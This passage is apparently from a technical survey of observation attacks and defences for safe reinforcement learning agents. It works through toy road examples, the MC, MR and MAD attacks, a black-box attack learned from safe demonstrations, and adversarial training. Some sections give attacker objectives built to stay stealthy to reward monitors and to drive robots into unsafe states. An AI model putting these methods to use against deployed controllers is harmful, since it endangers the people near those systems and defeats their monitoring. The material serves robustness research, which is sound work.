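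This result also makes the search manageable. With 100 states and five permitted observations in each, there are 5^100 deterministic, memoryless adversaries, or about 8 × 10^69. Each application of T compares only 500 observations. Larger tasks need approximations, such as training a neural network as the adversary.

### The guarantee from the true MC attack

The true maximum-cost (MC) attack is the adversary that attains the worst-case cost. If a policy's expected cost under this attack is at most κ, its expected cost is also at most κ under every other attack within the same perturbation sets, including attacks that target the reward.

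The guarantee also holds for every smaller radius, because a smaller ball lies inside the larger one and gives the adversary fewer options. Kraske and colleagues prove the corresponding property for their perturbed POMDPs and use it to find the largest safe deviation by interval search. The same search works for an attack radius. Halving the interval from 0 to 0.1 seven times, and computing the worst-case cost once each time, locates the largest safe radius in that interval to within 0.001.

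However, the guarantee holds only for the true MC attack. Liu and colleagues also use the name for an attack that they compute from Q_c^π, the expected cost of an action if the attack then stops. They treat the two attacks as the same in their proof, but the two can differ. For the cautious vehicle in F, both actions have an expected cost of 0 if the attack then stops, so the computed attack may show N, which keeps the vehicle in F for ever at no cost. Under the true MC attack, the cost is 4.737.

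The difference also matters in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a simulated drone against the computed MC attack. In testing, its average episode cost was 3.0 under that attack and 13.5 under an attack designed to increase its reward. Costs varied widely between episodes, but a policy that passes a test against the computed attack may not be safe against every attack of the same radius.

Liu and colleagues add a guarantee for the maximum-reward (MR) attack. If a policy stays within the cost limit under the true MR attack, no attack of that radius can turn it into a tempting policy, because a policy within the limit cannot earn more reward than the best safe policy, and no other attack produces a higher reward than the MR attack. This is weaker than a guarantee of safety, because a policy can violate the limit without being tempting. For example, a vehicle that drives over the edge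 and stalls there incurs costs but earns no reward.

### Why no memoryless policy need be best everywhere

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic, memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues show with a three-state example that this can fail under observation attacks. The states S1, S2 and S3 form a ring, and in each the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for moving on from S1, for staying in S2 and for staying in S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show any of the three states at any time. (The paper's list of transitions contains misprints, but its rewards and values fit this description.)

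Without an attack, the best policy moves on from S1 and stays in S2 and S3, which earns 100 from any starting state. Under attack, this policy earns nothing. The adversary shows S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays, and shows S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent moves on. The same happens to any deterministic policy that takes different actions for different observations. The only other deterministic policies are always staying and always moving on.

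| Policy | Reward from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The last four policies ignore the observation, so the adversary cannot affect them. From S1, tossing a fair coin beats every deterministic policy, though from S2 and S3 it earns only half as much as always staying. The agent needs to leave S1 but stay in the other two states. It cannot tell the states apart, so the coin helps by making it sometimes leave and sometimes stay.

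Zhang and colleagues use only the fair coin, but staying with probability 0.9 is better from all three states. It is also close to the best that any memoryless policy can guarantee from S1, because the adversary can show any such policy the same state at every step, so the agent always stays with the same probability.

However, no memoryless policy is best from all three states. To earn 100 from S2, the agent must stay at every step, whatever it observes. But this policy also keeps it in S1 forever, where it earns nothing. This conflict does not arise in a robust Markov decision process with an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set, where the agent sees the true state and some policy is best from every starting state.

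One solution is to fix the probability of each starting state. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, study teams in which each agent has its own adversary. They too find that there may be no policy that is best from every state. But if there are finitely many states and actions, some policy maximises the worst-case value averaged over the starting states. If Zhang and colleagues' agent always starts in S1, that policy stays with a probability of about 0.9. If all three starting states are equally likely, it always stays, and its average worst-case value is 66.7.

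The SA-CMDP already averages over starting states, so it avoids this conflict. Adding a cost limit does not change the conclusion in a finite problem. There are only finitely many deterministic adversaries, and the reward and cost under each one change continuously with the policy's action probabilities, so the worst-case reward and cost do too. Therefore, if any memoryless policies meet the limit under every attack, one of them has the highest worst-case reward in that group.

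### Readings of the robust objective

Liu and colleagues write the robust problem as

maximise V_r(π∘ν) subject to V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ, for all ν

The cost limit must hold under every permitted adversary. The reward also depends on the adversary ν, but the formula doesn't specify which ν the designer should use there. This choice can change the reward greatly. The cautious vehicle earns 5.263 with true readings, 10 under the MC attack, and 0 under the attack that minimizes its reward, which always shows N in F.

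| Reward measured under | Objective, with V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ for all ν | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| True readings | maximise V_r(π) | The best performance without an attack |
| The attack worst for reward | maximise min_ν V_r(π∘ν) | The highest reward that no attack can reduce |
| The MC attack | maximise V_r(π∘ν_MC) | The best performance under the attack that causes the most cost |

A simpler sensor shows how these readings can lead to different policies. Suppose the sensor on the road is always correct in N and D, but an adversary may show N when the vehicle is in F. With κ = 1, compare three policies:

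| Policy | Reward with true readings | Lowest reward under attack | Highest cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward in F and D, and on 21.1% of visits to N | 6.263 | 2.381 | 1 |
| Forward 35.5% of the time in F and N, always in D | 4.130 | 4.130 | 1 |
| Forward in F and D, and on 35.5% of visits to N | 6.945 | 4.130 | 1.681 |

If the designer measures the reward with true readings, the policy in the top row is best. It is also best under the MC reading, because the attack that most increases its cost shows the truth in F. If the designer wants the highest guaranteed reward, the policy in the middle row is best. Its reward with true readings is about a third lower than the top row's, but its reward under attack is much higher.

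A designer who uses one fixed adversary for both reward and cost could arrive at the unsafe policy in the bottom row. Suppose the adversary always shows N in F. The agent then never observes F during training, so training does not determine how it should act on that reading. Under this adversary, the policies in the middle and bottom rows behave identically, with a reward of 4.130 and a cost of 1. With true readings, the bottom policy always goes forward in F and exceeds the limit.

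"For all ν" could also be read literally, as requiring a single policy to earn the highest reward under every adversary. Such a policy generally doesn't exist. For example, with the simpler sensor, the best policy for true readings goes forward on 21.1% of visits to N, while the best policy for constant false readings in F does so on 35.5%.

Liu and colleagues' Lagrangian method uses the same ν for reward and cost, and updates it as the policy changes. If ν is the true MC attack, the method matches the MC reading and enforces the limit against every adversary. However, this reading counts any reward the agent earns because it was misled, such as the cautious vehicle's 10. The reward can also jump when two attacks tie for the highest cost, so a best policy may not exist.

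The other two interpretations are easier to justify. If attacks are rare, maximising the reward with true readings makes sense, since the limit protects the vehicle during an attack. If the vehicle must finish its task even under attack, the worst-case reward is the better measure.

### Policies with memory

On the original road, where the adversary can confuse any two neighbouring states, a vehicle without memory must give up much of its reward to guarantee that it meets the cost limit. With κ = 1, the only deterministic memoryless policies that meet the limit under every attack never leave F, so they earn no reward. A vehicle that goes forward with probability 0.387 in every state guarantees a reward of 3.871 at a cost of 1. No other memoryless policy can guarantee more, because the adversary is allowed to show N in every state.

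With memory, the vehicle can guarantee a reward of 6.263. Before the run, it randomly chooses either to go forward throughout, with probability 0.211, or to alternate between forward and back. Its expected cost is exactly 1, and because it never uses the sensor, no observation attack can affect it. No policy could guarantee a higher reward, because 6.263 is also the best available without an attack.

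Memory also helps in the three-state example if the agent knows that it starts in S1, since it can move once and then stay forever, earning 100. If it doesn't know where it starts, an adversary can hide the starting state by showing the same state at every step, so no policy can earn 100 from both S1 and S2.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues looked for the same benefit in harder tasks. The history-dependent policy for their grid world needed only eight memory settings, but POMDP solvers cannot handle large problems. The researchers therefore compared LSTM agents with agents without memory on simulated robots. They trained some agents normally and others in alternation with an adversary that learned to attack them.

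The table gives each agent's average reward under the most damaging of six types of attack.

| Task | Radius ε | Normal training, no memory | Normal training, LSTM | Trained with adversary, no memory | Trained with adversary, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | 0.15 | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

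Memory made little difference without adversarial training, and on HalfCheetah the LSTM agent did worse. With adversarial training, the LSTM agent did better on all four tasks. Each reported agent had the median robustness of the 21 trained for its setup, which reduces the influence of lucky runs. However, the advantage on HalfCheetah was 315, while the standard deviations across episodes were about 2,100 and 1,500.

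These tasks had no cost limit, so they offer only indirect evidence about safety. The attacks may also have been weaker than the worst case for the LSTM agents, because the worst false observation for an agent with memory can depend on what the agent remembers. The theory behind the learned adversary assumes a policy without memory, and the published algorithm chooses each false observation based only on the current state.

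## Why a cost limit changes which attacks are strong

Ordinary reinforcement learning measures success only by reward, so researchers judge an observation attack by how much reward it takes away. Under a cost limit, this measure can rank attacks in the wrong order. In the road example, showing N in F takes away all of the cautious vehicle's reward but adds no cost, while showing F in N raises its reward but pushes its cost far above the limit.

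### Tempting policies, effectiveness and stealthiness

Let π* be an optimal policy, which earns at least as much as any other policy that satisfies the cost limit. Liu and colleagues call a policy π′ tempting if

V_r(π′) > V_r(π*)

Tempting policies are defined only by their reward, but they all break the cost limit too. If a tempting policy had a cost of at most κ, it would satisfy the limit and earn more than π*, which contradicts the optimality of π*. On the road with κ = 1, the best safe reward is 6.263, so any policy that earns more must have a cost above 1.

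Liu and colleagues then measure an attack ν on a policy π in two ways:

effectiveness: V_c(π∘ν) − V_c(π)

stealthiness: V_r(π∘ν) − V_r(π)

An attack is effective if it adds any cost, and stealthy if it does not lower the reward. An effective attack need not break the limit, so raising the cost from 0.2 to 0.4 counts even when the limit is 5.

The maximum-reward (MR) attack chooses ν to maximize V_r(π∘ν). Suppose it raises the reward of an optimal policy π* even slightly. The attacked policy π*∘ν is an ordinary policy on the true states and earns more than π*, so it is tempting and its cost exceeds κ. Since the cost of π* was at most κ, the attack has raised the cost without lowering the reward, which makes it both effective and stealthy. The attacker doesn't need to know the cost function or the limit.

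The argument requires a radius large enough to raise the reward, and a policy that is optimal among all policies, including those its neural network cannot represent. Trained policies are usually not optimal in this sense. If a policy earns g less than the best safe policy, the argument applies only when an attack raises its reward by more than g. For example, the cautious vehicle earns 1 less than the best safe policy. A sensor that shows it F on a random 10% of visits to N raises its reward by 0.474 and its cost to 0.474, which is still within the limit.

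### Why an optimal policy has no slack

If tempting policies exist and the agent may mix whole runs, an optimal policy's expected cost is exactly κ, because the agent could otherwise use the remaining allowance on a few runs of a tempting policy. A finite problem doesn't require mixing whole runs, because a memoryless policy that randomises at each step can match the average reward and cost of any mixture, as the road vehicle does by choosing at random on each visit to N. A neural network may not be able to represent such a policy, so the result need not hold for trained agents. Liu and colleagues argue instead that most tasks don't require mixing because the attainable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set, but this shows only that some policy has a cost of exactly κ, not that this policy has the highest reward.

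If a policy's cost is exactly at the limit κ, any attack that adds cost breaks the limit. Liu and colleagues use this to motivate the maximum-cost (MC) attack, which chooses ν to maximize V_c(π∘ν).

### How each attack chooses a false observation

The maximal-action-difference (MAD) attack comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on ordinary reinforcement learning. It looks for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities most:

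ν_MAD(s) = argmax_{s̃∈B(s)} D_KL(π(·|s̃) ‖ π(·|s))

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The policies in these experiments are Gaussian, with noise that does not depend on the state, so the divergence grows with the square of the change in the average action. MAD therefore pushes the action as far as it can from the intended one, whether or not the new action is dangerous.

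Liu and colleagues' adaptive MAD attack makes the same change only in risky states, where the unattacked policy's expected cost V_c^π(s) is above a threshold. In their experiments, they rank a batch of states by this cost and attack roughly the top tenth.

The MC and MR attacks use critics, which are neural networks that estimate the expected total cost or reward after an action. For MC, the formula is

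ν_MC(s) = argmax_{s̃∈B(s)} Σ_a π(a|s̃)·Q_c^π(s,a)

MR uses the reward critic Q_r^π instead. The attacker starts from the true observation and adjusts it in small steps within B(s) to increase Q_r^π, using the gradient through the critic and the policy. The critic always receives the true state.

The table below shows each rule applied to the best policy on the road for κ = 1. This policy always goes forward in F and D, and goes forward on 21.1% of visits to N. The second row shows the attack that lowers the reward most.

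| Attack | Shown in F | Shown in N | Shown in D | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | F | N | D | 6.263 | 1 |
| Lowest reward | N | N | N | 2.111 | 0.337 |
| MAD | N | F | N | 3.371 | 1.597 |
| Adaptive MAD, only in N | F | F | D | 10 | 4.737 |
| MC | F | F | D | 10 | 4.737 |
| MR | F | F | D | 10 | 4.737 |

The attack that lowers the reward most also makes the vehicle safer, because the vehicle rarely goes forward far enough to reach the edge. MAD sends the vehicle over the edge whenever it is in N, but usually makes it go back in F and D, so the vehicle reaches N less often. Adaptive MAD avoids this by attacking only in N, where the expected cost is highest. Adaptive MAD matches the MC attack here because the only way to change the vehicle's action much in N is to make it go forward. In another environment, the largest change of action in a risky state might be a swerve away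 from danger.

### The computed attack is one step of improvement

Liu and colleagues' MC formula uses the critic of the unattacked policy, so an attacker who follows it chooses each false observation as if the attack would stop right after. The resulting attack can therefore be weaker than the worst case, as the previous section showed for the cautious vehicle.

The formula still guarantees that, with an exact critic, the computed MC attack cannot lower the expected cost and the computed MR attack cannot lower the expected reward. The true observation always belongs to B(s), so the attacker never has to choose an observation that is worse for the attack than the true one. By the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, if these choices are at least as good for the attacker as the true observation in every state, they remain so when the attacker makes them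 at every step.

An attacker can get closer to the worst case by computing the critic of the attacked policy and using it to choose the observations again. Against the cautious vehicle, in the first round the attacker shows F when the vehicle is in N, but may also hold the vehicle in F. The new critic assigns a cost of at least 1 to being in N under attack, so going forward from F has an expected cost of at least 0.9, while going back has an expected cost of 0. In the second round, the attacker therefore shows the true state when the vehicle is in F, and the cost from F reaches its maximum of 4.737. In any finite problem, enough rounds lead to the worst case, but Liu and colleagues' attack uses only one.

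### Tests on six simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues tested these attacks on three simulated robots (a car, a drone and the four-legged Ant) and two tasks, Run and Circle. Run is the task described earlier for the car. In Circle, a robot earns reward for moving quickly around a circle that extends beyond the safe region, and incurs a cost outside that region.

All the robots learned the same way as the car, with a cost limit of 5 and no defence against attacks. The table gives average episode reward, then average episode cost, at the radii listed earlier, over five training seeds with 50 episodes each.

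| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Adaptive MAD | MC | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 553 / 16.7 | 501 / 0.0 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 347 / 20.5 | 351 / 48.3 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 700 / 2.2 | 692 / 7.1 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 404 / 29.6 | 181 / 4.9 | 407 / 21.9 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
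| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 659 / 14.3 | 265 / 42.0 | 635 / 29.0 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 184 / 4.9 | 178 / 4.9 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

The Car-Run results match the theory closely. MAD cut the car's reward by about a tenth and left its cost near zero, so it did less harm than random noise. The MC and MR attacks raised the reward by about a tenth and pushed the cost far over the limit.

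An attack designed only to lower the reward was also harmless in the tasks where Liu and colleagues report it. It cut the reward to 497 on Car-Run, 265 on Drone-Run, 498 on Ant-Run and 68 on Ant-Circle, with an average cost of at most 1.2. They don't report it for Car-Circle or Drone-Circle, where the MC and MR attacks caused both high costs and large losses of reward, so an attack that lowers the reward may well be dangerous in those two tasks.

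In five of the six tasks, the MC and MR attacks both caused more cost than any of the other three. The exception was Drone-Circle, where MAD caused the most cost. Plain MAD caused more cost than adaptive MAD on Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Drone-Circle, although Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive MAD is more effective.

On Ant-Run, the MR attack caused a cost of 121, compared with 66 for MC. No attack can cause a higher expected cost than the true MC attack, and discounting could hardly reverse a gap this large, so the computed MC attack fell far short of the worst case. One likely reason is that a well-trained policy seldom incurs a cost, so the cost critic has few examples to learn from, while the reward critic receives a signal at every step.

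Liu and colleagues also tried different weightings of the two objectives and found that none was consistently best. They suspect the result depends on which critic is more accurate. On Car-Circle, a mixture of three parts MC and one part MR caused a cost of 84.7, more than twice what MC alone caused in the main test (38.6).

The MR attack is meant to maximize reward, but on Drone-Circle it cut the reward from 707 to 122. With an exact critic, the attack could not have lowered the expected discounted reward, so the learned critic was probably wrong about the actions that the attack triggered. The drone would rarely have taken many of those actions in training.

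Crashes may also explain part of the result, because a drone that crashes early stops accumulating both reward and cost. A more dangerous attack can therefore produce a low episode cost. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports a different attack on one of Liu and colleagues' trained drones. As the radius grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of Drone-Circle episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, and the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264.

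Xu and colleagues ran similar tests with ten training seeds. On Car-Run, the MC attack raised the cost of an undefended policy from 0 to 282 and the reward from 814 to 882, while the cost under MAD was 0.2. On Ball-Run, in which a rolling ball does the Run task, the cost was 10.6 under MC and 49.0 under MAD. Their own attack, which uses linked perturbations to try to both lower the reward and raise the cost, produced a cost of 241.5 on Ball-Run but only 30.8 on Car-Run. No attack was the strongest on every task, so a low cost under one of them is weak evidence of safety.

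### Why policies below the limit are still vulnerable

According to the theory, an optimal policy is vulnerable because its cost is exactly at the limit. The trained policies had unattacked costs below the limit of 5, and four of the six were under 1.4. The drone on Drone-Run had no recorded cost without an attack, but a cost of 79 in a 100-step episode under MC. Drone-Circle and Ant-Circle started closest to the limit, and neither had the largest increase. An average cost near the limit therefore cannot explain the vulnerability.

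The physical distance from a violation probably matters more. A car incurs no cost until it exceeds the speed limit, and then incurs one at every step it stays above it. Since speed earns reward, training pushes the car towards the limit, where a small throttle error can push it over. An average cost of 184 over 200 steps would fit a car that accelerates for about 16 steps and then speeds until the end. The expected cost is zero however close the car is to the limit while staying below it, so it does not measure this risk.

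Results from other training algorithms give some support for this explanation. Liu and colleagues attacked policies trained with constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO), first-order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS), and soft actor-critic (SAC) with a Lagrange multiplier. The table lists their Car-Run policies in order of reward without an attack, which depends mainly on the distance covered. SAC also rewards random behaviour, and its entropy weight sets how strongly.

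| Algorithm | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost under MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID multiplier | 561 | 0.2 | 184.0 |
| SAC, entropy weight 0.1 | 545 | 0.3 | 167.8 |
| CVPO | 530 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| SAC, entropy weight 0.01 | 521 | 0.2 | 73.3 |
| SAC, entropy weight 0.001 | 516 | 0.5 | 90.5 |
| FOCOPS | 509 | 0.0 | 27.0 |
| SAC, entropy weight 0.0001 | 435 | 0.0 | 41.9 |

The two fastest cars had much higher costs than the rest, but CVPO's car was the third fastest and had the lowest cost under attack. The policies also differ in smoothness and in the quality of their critics, so speed is unlikely to be the only cause.

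The SAC experiments also tested whether more random policies withstand attacks better, and the largest entropy weight gave the highest cost under attack. The smoothness bounds suggest instead that randomness might help, because it makes the action probabilities change less when the observation changes.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* found a clearer effect of speed. On CarRun, its cars trained with FOCOPS drove more slowly than the one trained with PPO, earning 721 to 794 instead of 853. The FOCOPS cars incurred no cost at radii up to 0.10, even when the attacker could compute gradients through their policies. At a radius of 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the PPO car.

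### What a reward monitor would notice

The MR attack was stealthy by the strict definition in four of Liu and colleagues' six tasks, and the MC attack in only one, Car-Run. The definition ignores increases in reward because, Liu and colleagues argue, operators usually set a minimum for task performance but no maximum. A vehicle that arrives late looks faulty, but it is hard to say how early it would have to arrive to raise an alarm.

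An operator who did set a maximum would easily detect the attack on Car-Run, because it raised the reward by 64 and the standard deviation without an attack was about 1. A reward monitor could not detect the MC attack on Ant-Circle. The reward fell from 186.7 to 185.9, with a standard deviation of about 29, while the cost rose from 4.5 to 67. The strict definition still doesn't count this attack as stealthy, because the average reward fell slightly.

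Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore allow a small loss. An attack is stealthy in their sense if it lowers the reward by at most η_R, the largest drop that the monitor tolerates. Their attacker faces a constrained problem of its own:

maximise V_c(π∘ν) subject to V_r(π∘ν) ≥ V_r(π) − η_R

With η_R = 1, the attack on Ant-Circle would qualify.

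Zhu and colleagues study teams in which the attacker falsifies the observations of only some agents. They point out that the harm from attacking several agents together need not equal the sum of the harms from attacking each alone. For example, two vehicles in neighbouring lanes may each be able to drift towards the other safely, but collide if both drift at once. Agents that are not under attack may also move out of the way.

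The attack first chooses harmful actions for the compromised agents jointly, assuming that the remaining agents respond so as to reduce the cost most. It then looks for false observations that bring each compromised agent close to its chosen action. The formula for choosing the actions omits η_R, so it does not by itself ensure that the attack is stealthy.

Zhu and colleagues report that their attack caused higher costs than existing attacks on several multi-agent tasks while preserving the task reward. They also prove an upper bound on the added cost that grows with the square of the number of compromised agents but only linearly with the perturbation radius. They therefore suggest that compromising more agents may do more harm than using larger perturbations. But an upper bound does not show how fast the actual cost grows, and bounds of this kind can be very loose.

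### An attack learned from safe demonstrations

MAD needs the gradients of the attacked policy, and adaptive MAD, MC and MR also need a critic. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* removes these requirements. Its attacker has recordings of safe behaviour, an environment that matches the task, and the task reward, and can read and change the controller's observations during the attack. It cannot see the controller's network, gradients or critics, cannot submit test inputs to the controller, and has no description of what counts as unsafe.

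In the simulations, the attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes and trains three models.

1. A dynamics model learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. A stand-in policy practises in the matching environment, where it earns the task reward but pays a penalty in states that the third model marks as suspicious.
3. A constraint model learns to give recorded states a score of −1 and states from the stand-in's practice runs a score of +1. A high score therefore marks states that the safe controller seldom visits.

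The attacker alternates between training the stand-in policy and updating the constraint model. It can learn about danger from recordings of safe behaviour because a policy that pursues reward will try high-reward states that the safe controller avoids. However, the constraint model only learns how the two policies differ, so it can wrongly flag a harmless state that the stand-in reaches through poor driving.

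At each step of the attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

ĉ(f(o, π̂(o + δ)))

Here o is the true observation, π̂ is the stand-in policy, f is the dynamics model and ĉ is the constraint score. The attacker makes 25 small changes to δ and then sends o + δ to the real controller. The attack works only if the controller reacts to the false observation similarly to the stand-in.

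The paper tested this on one trained policy in each of five simulated environments, at three radii each. Four of the policies came from Liu and colleagues. In 12 of the 15 conditions, the attack caused more cost than every form of random noise, the only other attacks in the main comparison that needed no access to the controller. In seven of those 12, it also caused more cost than both the MC and MR attacks.

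| Environment | Largest radius | Cost, no attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |

The attack did worse than random noise on CarRun at a radius of 0.05, where its cost was only 1.88, and on DroneRun at 0.05 and 0.10. In MetaDrive, the cost counts only steps above 10 km/h, while collisions and leaving the road end the episode without adding to the cost. The attack beat MC and MR at all three radii in MetaDrive. Part of this lead may come from a speed filter in the controller, which the reference attacks' gradients did not account for.

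On MetaDrive, reward fell only slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7 at the largest radius. On DroneRun, it rose with the radius from 829 to 964, which the paper cites as evidence that reward can mask a loss of safety. But the same drone earned 1,137 without an attack, so an operator who knew its normal reward could have noticed the drop.

To check whether the constraint model mattered, the paper replaced it with models trained on randomly shuffled labels. The attacker could use the real policy's gradients in this test. At a radius of 0.10, attacks using the properly trained model caused a cost of 100.7 on CarCircle and 267.1 on DroneRun, compared with 52.8 and 83.9 for attacks using the shuffled-label models. The constraint model had therefore learned something useful about danger, even though nobody had labelled any state as unsafe.

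The recordings do not have to come from the attacked controller. In 33 further conditions with independently trained policies, recordings from another policy for the same task caused about as much cost as the target's own, with a median ratio of 1.03. The other policy's recordings beat random noise in 25 conditions and the target's own did so in 19, so the attack was less reliable across these policies than in the main test, where it succeeded 12 out of 15 times. On CarRun, the attack failed with the targets' own recordings but worked with recordings from another policy, so a failed attempt does not show that a controller is safe.

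The paper also tested the attack on a small robot car driving segments of up to 300 steps on an indoor track. When the attack changed the processed camera data and the speed readings within a radius of 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 segments, after a median of 93 steps. It stayed on the track in all five segments with random noise of the same radius and in all 20 segments without an attack.

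Two versions of MAD that used the same stand-in policy made the robot leave the track in 10 of 25 segments. When the attacker had the real policy's gradients, both the new objective and one version of MAD succeeded in all five of their segments. The learned constraint therefore seems to have helped mainly when the attacker had to rely on an imperfect copy of the policy. An attack that used the robot's own cost critic succeeded in only three of ten segments. According to the paper, the critic's output barely changed within the permitted radius, and following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle.

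The robot's reported cost of 65% under attack counts each step that breaks a speed or turning limit, and also every step that remains after the robot leaves the track. A robot that leaves after 93 steps therefore scores at least 69%, even if it never broke either limit. In the robot's own decision problem, however, leaving the track reduces the reward by 10 and adds no cost. The test shows that the attack can make a real robot fail, but anyone watching the robot's reward would easily notice the failure.

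## Training and certifying policies against observation attacks

The policies attacked in the previous section had learned from true observations. The simplest defences train the policy to react less to small changes in its input, or train it on false observations. Researchers disagree about which works better, largely because they tested the two defences with different attacks and radii.

### Penalising sensitivity to the observation

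State-adversarial PPO (SA-PPO), which Zhang and colleagues developed for ordinary reinforcement learning, makes a policy smoother around the states it visits. Liu and colleagues added a Lagrange multiplier to it so that it could enforce a cost limit. In the resulting algorithm, SA-PPO-Lagrangian, the agent gathers its experience with true observations. For each recorded state s, an attack then finds a false observation ν(s), and the training loss gains the penalty

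β·D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ν(s)))

where β is a weight. The update treats the action probabilities at s as correct and changes only those at ν(s).

Suppose the false observation shifts one coordinate of a Gaussian policy's mean action by d and leaves its standard deviation σ unchanged. The penalty is then β·d²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.1, a shift of 0.05 adds 0.125β to the loss and a shift of 0.1 adds 0.5β. Shifts of the same size add the same penalty whether they steer the robot into a hazard or slow it down on open ground.

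This training provides no guarantee about cost because it lowers the average penalty over the states in the recorded runs, while the smoothness bounds discussed earlier need a limit that holds in every state.

When the MAD attack supplied ν(s), the method worked fairly well on Car-Run. The highest average cost under any of five attacks (random noise, MAD, adaptive MAD, MC and MR) fell from 184 to 14, still above the limit of 5. The method helped little or did harm on the other tasks. The highest cost fell from 79 to 57 on Drone-Run but rose from 89 to 126 on Car-Circle.

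Replacing MAD in training with an attack designed to elicit unsafe behavior can greatly reduce reward. Liu and colleagues tried both MC and MR, and in four of the twelve combinations of attack and task the robot earned less than 30% of the undefended policy's reward. With MR, the drone on Drone-Run earned 0.3 instead of 346.

The road example shows how this can happen. The cautious vehicle goes forward in F and back in N. When it is in N, the MR attack shows it F, because going forward yields more reward. The penalty then makes the policy's action at F resemble its action at N, which trains the vehicle to go back in F. When the vehicle is in F, the MR attack leaves the observation unchanged, because going forward already yields the higher reward, and the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore only pushes the policy towards going back, and a vehicle that always goes back never leaves F and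 gets no reward.

MAD also shows N when the vehicle is in F, which pushes the action at N towards going forward. The two pressures oppose each other, so the policy is less likely to collapse. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms, saying that the MR attack selects observations that lead to high reward and the penalty makes the policy act there as it does in less rewarding states. They add that MC can cause the same failure because dangerous actions often earn high reward.

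### Training under attack

Adversarial training exposes the agent to false observations while it gathers experience. Liu and colleagues' version repeats four steps.

1. The agent acts in the simulator while an MC or MR attack falsifies its observations.
2. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier updates the policy, using the reward and cost that the agent obtained under attack.
3. The reward and cost critics learn from the same runs, because the attack needs them and PPO does not normally train critics of this kind.
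4. The attack radius grows by a fixed amount until it reaches ε.

The policy learns from the false observations, but the critics receive the true states, which a simulator can supply. Training uses no smoothness penalty. The multiplier now responds to the cost under attack, so the policy must leave a margin it would not need with accurate sensors.

Training starts with a small attack radius because a strong attack early on can stop the agent from exploring. On the road at full radius, any deterministic memoryless policy that meets κ = 1 under every attack never leaves F. An agent trained at full radius from the first run might therefore learn to stand still before it learns to drive.

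Computing each attack takes up to 10 milliseconds, which slows training. Liu and colleagues warn that the added computation could rule out the method in real applications. They also expect training to become less stable on complex, high-dimensional tasks.

The table compares their defences. Each cell gives the average reward without an attack, then the highest average cost under any of the five attacks. The cost limit was 5, and the radius was the same in training and testing.

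| Task | No defence | Random noise in training | Smoothness penalty, MAD | Smoothness penalty, MC | Adversarial training, MC | Adversarial training, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184.1 | 557 / 183.9 | 534 / 13.8 | 552 / 3.3 | 506 / 0.0 | 498 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79.0 | 343 / 33.3 | 339 / 56.9 | 223 / 23.0 | 263 / 13.5 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 120.7 | 698 / 81.0 | 700 / 122.7 | 383 / 38.5 | 615 / 5.3 | 596 / 1.6 |
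| Car-Circle | 447 / 89.2 | 430 / 103.5 | 436 / 126.3 | 439 / 91.1 | 270 / 9.0 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 42.0 | 729 / 32.8 | 600 / 72.8 | 480 / 54.7 | 310 / 11.2 | 358 / 12.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 80.6 | 140 / 54.5 | 198 / 82.2 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 122 / 9.0 | 123 / 5.7 |

Adversarial training reduced the cost far more than the other defences, apart from the Ant that had stopped earning reward. It also reduced the reward, by about a tenth on Car-Run, two-fifths on Car-Circle and half on Drone-Circle. In the Circle tasks, the path with the highest reward leaves the safe region, so a robot that stays away from the boundary loses much of its reward.

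On Car-Run, training with random noise did not protect the car against the MC attack. Its cost was 1.0 under random noise but 184 under MC, the same as the undefended car's.

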